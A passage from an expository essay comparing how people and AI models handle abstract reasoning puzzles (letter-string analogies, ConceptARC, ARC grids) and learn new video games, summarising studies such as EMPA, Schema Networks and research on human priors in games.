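An analogy only has to preserve the relations that matter to the question, whereas a homomorphism has to preserve every reward and transition. More than one analogy can therefore fit the same problem. In another problem, x k l y w changes to x y l k w. The rule could be to put the letters in alphabetical order or to swap the second and fourth letters. The first rule turns h r q a j into j r q a h, and the second turns it into h a q r j. Webb and colleagues count only the first answer as correct because its rule is more abstract. About 39% of people's wrong answers to such puzzles follow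 a valid alternative rule, so a wrong answer doesn't always mean someone failed to find a rule.

### Analogies in altered alphabets

If a solver relies on relations, changing the alphabet shouldn't matter much. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested this on people and three GPT models by moving 2 to 20 letters of the alphabet to new positions or replacing the letters with symbols. On the simplest puzzles, people got 75% right across all the alphabets and GPT-4 got 45%. People did about equally well in every alphabet, while the models did much worse in the altered ones.

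People did worse on harder puzzles. When the second string also differed from the first in some other way, such as running backwards, people's score fell to 36% and GPT-4's to 27%. With three such differences, the scores were 26% and 20%.

GPT-4 also had trouble with a trivial change to another kind of puzzle, a grid of digits with one entry missing. When the gap was in the bottom right corner, GPT-4 solved 81% of the puzzles and people solved 72%. When the gap could be anywhere, GPT-4 solved 48% and people solved 77%. GPT-4 could correctly identify where the gap was, so it hadn't misread the layout. A gap at the end is probably easier for a model that has to answer at once, because filling it continues the text.

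Webb and colleagues, who had earlier reported that GPT-3 could solve such analogies, replied that a scrambled alphabet also tests counting. A solver has to know each letter's position to see that v moved two places, and language models were bad at counting. When they let GPT-4 write and run code, it used the code to look up the positions and solved 40 of 60 problems with steps of one place and 30 of 60 with steps of two, about as many as people did.

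This comparison changed two things at once, because GPT-4 could reason step by step when it had code but had to answer immediately when it didn't. Better evidence for the counting explanation comes from ten of the problems, which required GPT-4 to add a letter two places further on. In nine of them, it assumed a step of one instead of using code to measure the step, and got the answer wrong. It got the answer right in the only one where it measured the step.

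The best models have since overcome the difficulty. Long and colleagues report that GPT-5.4 solved 99% of the problems with steps of one place and 97% of those with steps of two, where people had solved 51.5%. Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and a small Qwen model also beat the human score, but GLM-5.3 solved only 29.5%. All these problems use a single scrambled alphabet that has been public for years, so some models may have trained on it. But Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on newly generated planning tasks with random names, so memory probably does not explain the whole improvement.

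### Right answers from unintended rules

Even a correct answer may come from a rule that would fail elsewhere. To find out how often this happens, *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) asked three models to state their rules as well as their answers. The test used ConceptARC, a set of coloured-grid puzzles similar to Chollet's but simpler, each built around an idea such as "inside and outside". When *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) introduced the puzzles, people did much better on them than machines.

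In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects, and one person wrote almost exactly that. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by the number that stood for each colour, and removing the first two. This rule fitted the examples but gave the wrong answer in the test. The numbers were only labels for the colours, so no rule should have depended on their order.

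| | Correct answers | Share of correct answers with an unintended or wrong rule |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | About 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | About 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | About 19% |
| People | 73.0% | About 7% |

People's rules also mentioned objects and shapes more often, while the models' rules more often mentioned cells, rows and values. The comparison is uneven because people saw pictures and the models read grids of numbers, which people might also have used if they had seen them. About 19% of people's correct answers came with no rule or an unclear one. If all of those answers relied on unintended rules, people's share of unintended rules would be about 26%, close to o3's. That is unlikely, but the true gap could be smaller than the one in the table.

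When the models saw the puzzles as pictures, they sometimes stated the intended rule but failed to produce the correct grid. With tools for running code, o3 stated the rule for 40% of the puzzles but got the grid right for only 29%. Beger and colleagues conclude that accuracy can overestimate a model's grasp of the ideas when the puzzles are given as text and underestimate it when they are given as pictures.

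All three models date from 2025, and newer ones outscore most people on harder puzzles of this kind. Vahdati and colleagues report that the average person solved 60% of the second version of Chollet's puzzles, and the best model solved 84.6%. But two later studies suggest that models still don't always have a rule they can use freely.

Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, tested whether a model that can apply a puzzle's rule can also write the rule as a program, tell valid examples from invalid ones, invent a new example, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from an output to a possible input. On Chollet's original training puzzles, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 gave the correct output 84% to 89% of the time. Gemini passed all five further tests on 58% of the puzzles, GPT-5.4 on 47% and Claude on 38%. On fifty new puzzles, none of the five models tested passed all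 five tests on more than 8% of them.

Some of the drop is arithmetic, since a model that passed each test 90% of the time, independently, would pass all five only 59% of the time. Most of the models also ran with little reasoning effort. Still, a model sometimes wrote a correct program for a rule and then failed another test of the same rule. On the training puzzles, about four fifths of these wrong answers disagreed with the model's own program, so the model wasn't just applying a mistaken rule consistently. However, every test started a new conversation, so the model had to work out the rule again each time, whereas a person who had just written down the rule would normally remember it.

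Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, tested whether models can apply the same rule repeatedly. They gave several open-weight models three examples of each rule and ten new grids to apply it to. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, got at least one grid right in 93% of the puzzles but all ten right in 23%. Some of the failures may be slips in writing out a grid, as in a long Tower of Hanoi solution, but a solver that understood a simple rule well shouldn't slip so often.

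The same model nevertheless represents more than the puzzles' appearance. Mondorf and colleagues compared its internal states after it had read the examples. In its middle layers, the states for two puzzles with the same operation, such as moving or recolouring objects, were closer together than those for two puzzles with different operations about 73% of the time, against 50% by chance. The figure hardly changed when they compared only puzzles that looked alike. They haven't shown that the model uses this grouping to find its answers, but the result is evidence against the idea that models represent only surface features.

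Neither 2026 study measured how well people do on its tests, so we can't tell whether people would be much more consistent.

### Planning with a simplified model

Gemini failed to ignore the colour numbers, which were irrelevant. People have to be good at ignoring things because they can keep so little in mind. *People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (Ho, Abel and colleagues, 2021) proposes that people choose which causes and effects to think about before they plan. For example, someone about to drag a coffee table across a living room may think about how the table moves but leave out the couch. This makes the plan simpler, but the person may back into the couch.

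A good simplification balances these two consequences. Let $c$ be the set of causes and effects that a person keeps in mind, and $\pi_c$ the best plan based on that set. The value of the simplification is

$$\text{VOR}(c)=U(\pi_c)-C(c)$$

where $U(\pi_c)$ is how well the plan works in the real situation and $C(c)$ is the number of causes and effects in the set. Suppose that every move in a maze costs one point, as does every obstacle the person thinks about. If overlooking a wall would add four moves, thinking about it gains three points overall. Thinking about a wall in a corner that no sensible route comes near only costs a point.

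Ho and colleagues tested this by having 161 people each navigate twelve mazes with seven obstacles per maze. Afterwards, people reported being more aware of the obstacles that, according to the theory, they should have considered. To check that people weren't just noticing what they passed, the researchers also used mazes with obstacles that affected the choice of route but were far from the best route. The theory also predicted which of these obstacles people remembered. It contributed more to explaining their memory than any of ten alternatives, which included visual features and other theories of planning.

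So people can plan well with a model that is wrong in many details. Unlike a homomorphism, a person's simplified model can leave out real effects as long as the resulting plan works. But a detail the person left out may start to matter. For example, someone who has decided to fetch the key before going to the door has little reason to keep checking whether the door is still locked.

The theory doesn't explain how people find a good simplification. With seven obstacles there are 128 possible sets of them, and comparing a plan for each set would take more effort than planning with all seven. Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026), in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, suggest that people build the model as they go, by imagining how events will unfold, looking at where the imagined events lead, and adding an object only when it seems to matter. The paper's computer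 model makes good predictions although it considers only a small share of the objects.

### Learning the rules of a game

In a new game, people first have to find out what the objects do. On the *theory-based* account, they work out what kinds of object the game contains, what happens when the objects touch and how to win, and then plan with this theory. Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, built a program called EMPA that learns simple video games in this way. It uses Bayes' rule to judge each possible theory $\theta$:

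$$p(\theta\mid s,a)\propto p(s\mid\theta,a)\,p(\theta)$$

Here $p(\theta)$ is how plausible the theory was at the start, and $p(s\mid\theta,a)$ is how well it predicts the observed states $s$ after the actions $a$. In the corridor with the key and the door, an agent might at first consider it equally likely that the door opens for anyone and that it needs a key. If the agent tries to walk through the door without the key and doesn't move, that one failed move rules out the first theory and leaves the second, a rule the agent can use anywhere in the corridor.

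EMPA also looks for informative events. If it has never seen two kinds of object touch, it may plan a long series of moves just to see what happens when they do. When Tsividis and colleagues replaced this targeted exploration with random exploration, EMPA failed badly in games that require several steps in order before any reward. But an agent that has already touched a door has no untested contact to investigate there, so it might not discover that someone has later unlocked it.

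They compared EMPA with 300 people and with DDQN, a neural network that learns by trial and error how much reward to expect from each action. Across 90 games, they measured efficiency as

$$\kappa=\frac{\text{levels completed}}{\text{levels in the game}}\times\frac{\text{levels completed}}{\text{steps taken}}$$

A player who finishes all five levels of a game in 500 steps gets an efficiency score of 0.01, and one who needs 50,000 steps gets 0.0001. DDQN was more than 100 times less efficient than people in 67 of the 90 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient in 22. In one game, people could finish all five levels within 500 steps, while DDQN took 100,000 steps to win four and still hadn't won the fifth after a million. EMPA's efficiency was within a factor of ten of people's in 79 games.

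But EMPA had a large head start. It received a list of objects and their positions instead of having to find them on the screen, and it described its theories in the same language the designers had used to write the games. It still had a lot to learn, since a game with ten kinds of object could have more than $10^{37}$ sets of rules. The experiment shows that the right assumptions can make learning as fast as a person's, but it doesn't show that people make the same assumptions as EMPA.

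Learning the causes of events can also help when the layout changes. In *Schema Networks*, Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017) trained a system to learn local rules of the game Breakout, such as what happens when a ball meets a brick. (This system is unrelated to the Schema harness for ARC-AGI-3.) Each rule applies wherever the objects are, and the system plans backwards from a reward to the actions that would produce it. The table shows average scores after changes to the game, with no further training. A3C is a neural network that learns actions directly from rewards.

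| Change to the game | A3C, picture only | A3C, picture and object information | Schema Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paddle a few pixels higher | 0.60 | 11.10 | 41.42 |
| Wall in the middle | 9.55 | 8.00 | 35.22 |
| Target that keeps moving | 6.83 | 6.88 | 21.38 |
| Three balls to juggle, no bricks | −39.35 | −17.52 | −0.11 |

The Schema Network scored 36.33 on the ordinary game, so moving the paddle or adding a wall did it no harm. Kansky and colleagues don't report A3C's score on the ordinary game, so we can't tell how much of its low score came from the changes and how much from poor learning. They say people have no trouble with these variations, but they didn't test any people.

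DDQN and A3C are unlike the agents companies use now. GPT-6 Astra finished most of the ARC-AGI-3 levels in fewer actions than the median human tester, without a built-in language for describing games. The Schema harness has a language model do much of what EMPA does, including writing the rules as a program and planning with it. The main difference is that the language model itself has to identify the objects and choose how to describe them.

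### What people bring to a new game

People who learn a game within a few hundred steps rely on what they already know. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*. Their game has platforms, ladders, spikes, an enemy, a key and a door, and gives no instructions. The researchers drew several versions that looked different but had the same rules and shortest solution, and a different group of 120 people played each one.

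| What the drawing hid | Minutes to finish | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| What each object was | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| What each object was, with misleading pictures instead | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Where a player could walk and climb | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| The same, with no two platforms or ladders alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Which coloured blocks were objects at all | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All of this information | About 20 | About 40 |

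Nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door when it looked like a key, but only 42 of the 120 players did when it was a plain block. In the last version, people moved almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the level. So many gave up that the researchers had to raise the pay, and the 20 minutes may therefore understate how hard the game had become.

All these versions have the same structure, so this was a renaming test, and people did badly on it. But because the players hadn't learned the original game first, the results show how much familiar appearances help people learn a game, not whether someone who has mastered it could still play after every picture changed.

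Prior knowledge explains only part of people's speed. In a simpler game, hiding some of the familiar cues roughly doubled the number of key presses people needed, from 3,000 to 6,500. A learning network that started with no knowledge of the world needed about 4 million actions whether or not the cues were hidden. People without those cues still needed about 600 times fewer actions than the network, though they could draw on their other knowledge of games and objects.

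The network took nearly twice as many actions when objects of the same kind no longer looked alike. Its convolutional design builds in an assumption that people also make, that things that look alike behave alike.

People's knowledge can also mislead them. Another game had a robot, a princess and hidden rewards. All the players assumed the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. A program that moved at random earned almost four times as much reward as the players did.

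### Differences in kind and in degree

*Prior knowledge* once separated people and game-playing machines in kind, because networks like DDQN began with none. That is no longer true of language models, which have read about keys, ladders and locked doors, though this knowledge can also mislead them, as when GPT-5.5 mistook an unfamiliar game for Breakout. Models may still understand what they see less well than people do. Without tools, o3 solved only 6% of the ConceptARC puzzles from pictures, while people solved 73%. Newer models have probably improved a great deal, but robots still have trouble when a camera is moved.

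The *amount of experience* a learner needs depends on whether we count what it learned before the task. Within a single new game, the best agents now need no more experience than people do, at least when their harness preserves what they have seen. The average student learned the Learn2Play games less well than almost every agent. But a language model has read far more text than a person could in a lifetime. This difference is one of degree, though very large, and Chollet's measure counts earlier experience as well as new.

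Mondorf and colleagues trained a network with only 18 million parameters on their grid puzzles. With three examples of each rule, it got all ten test grids right in 2% of the puzzles. With 24 examples, it did so in 58%, more than any of the language models managed with three. The network could represent many of the rules, but three examples weren't enough for it to find them.

People seem better than models at *choosing what to ignore*, though only in degree. They stated fewer unintended rules in ConceptARC and were better at recognising altered riddles that no longer contained a trick. But the models tested in ConceptARC are old, and those in the riddle study answered without extended reasoning, so the advantage over the newest models may be small. People also make mistakes of this kind. Luchins's participants kept using a long formula when the numbers allowed a much shorter solution.

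*Active testing* once set people apart from networks, which explored at random, but the difference is now one of degree. Kimi K3 investigated the king's tastes in Poisoner much as EMPA would, while other agents in Learn2Play never tested the rules they had adopted. The best human players varied their actions more than Claude Opus 5 did. How well an agent tests its ideas depends on the model and on whether something prompts it to question them.

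Only lasting learning still looks like a difference in kind between people and agents. Practice changes a person's brain, but the agents' weights did not change during these tests. They carried over only text, such as notes or records of earlier attempts. Text can work very well over ten episodes of a game, and people's learning has limits too. Thorndike and Woodworth found that practice with rectangles helped people less with other shapes. But someone at the phone company who has learned to check for unpaid balances can do so without looking anything up, while the agent will do so only if its harness supplies the right note each time or its developers retrain the model.
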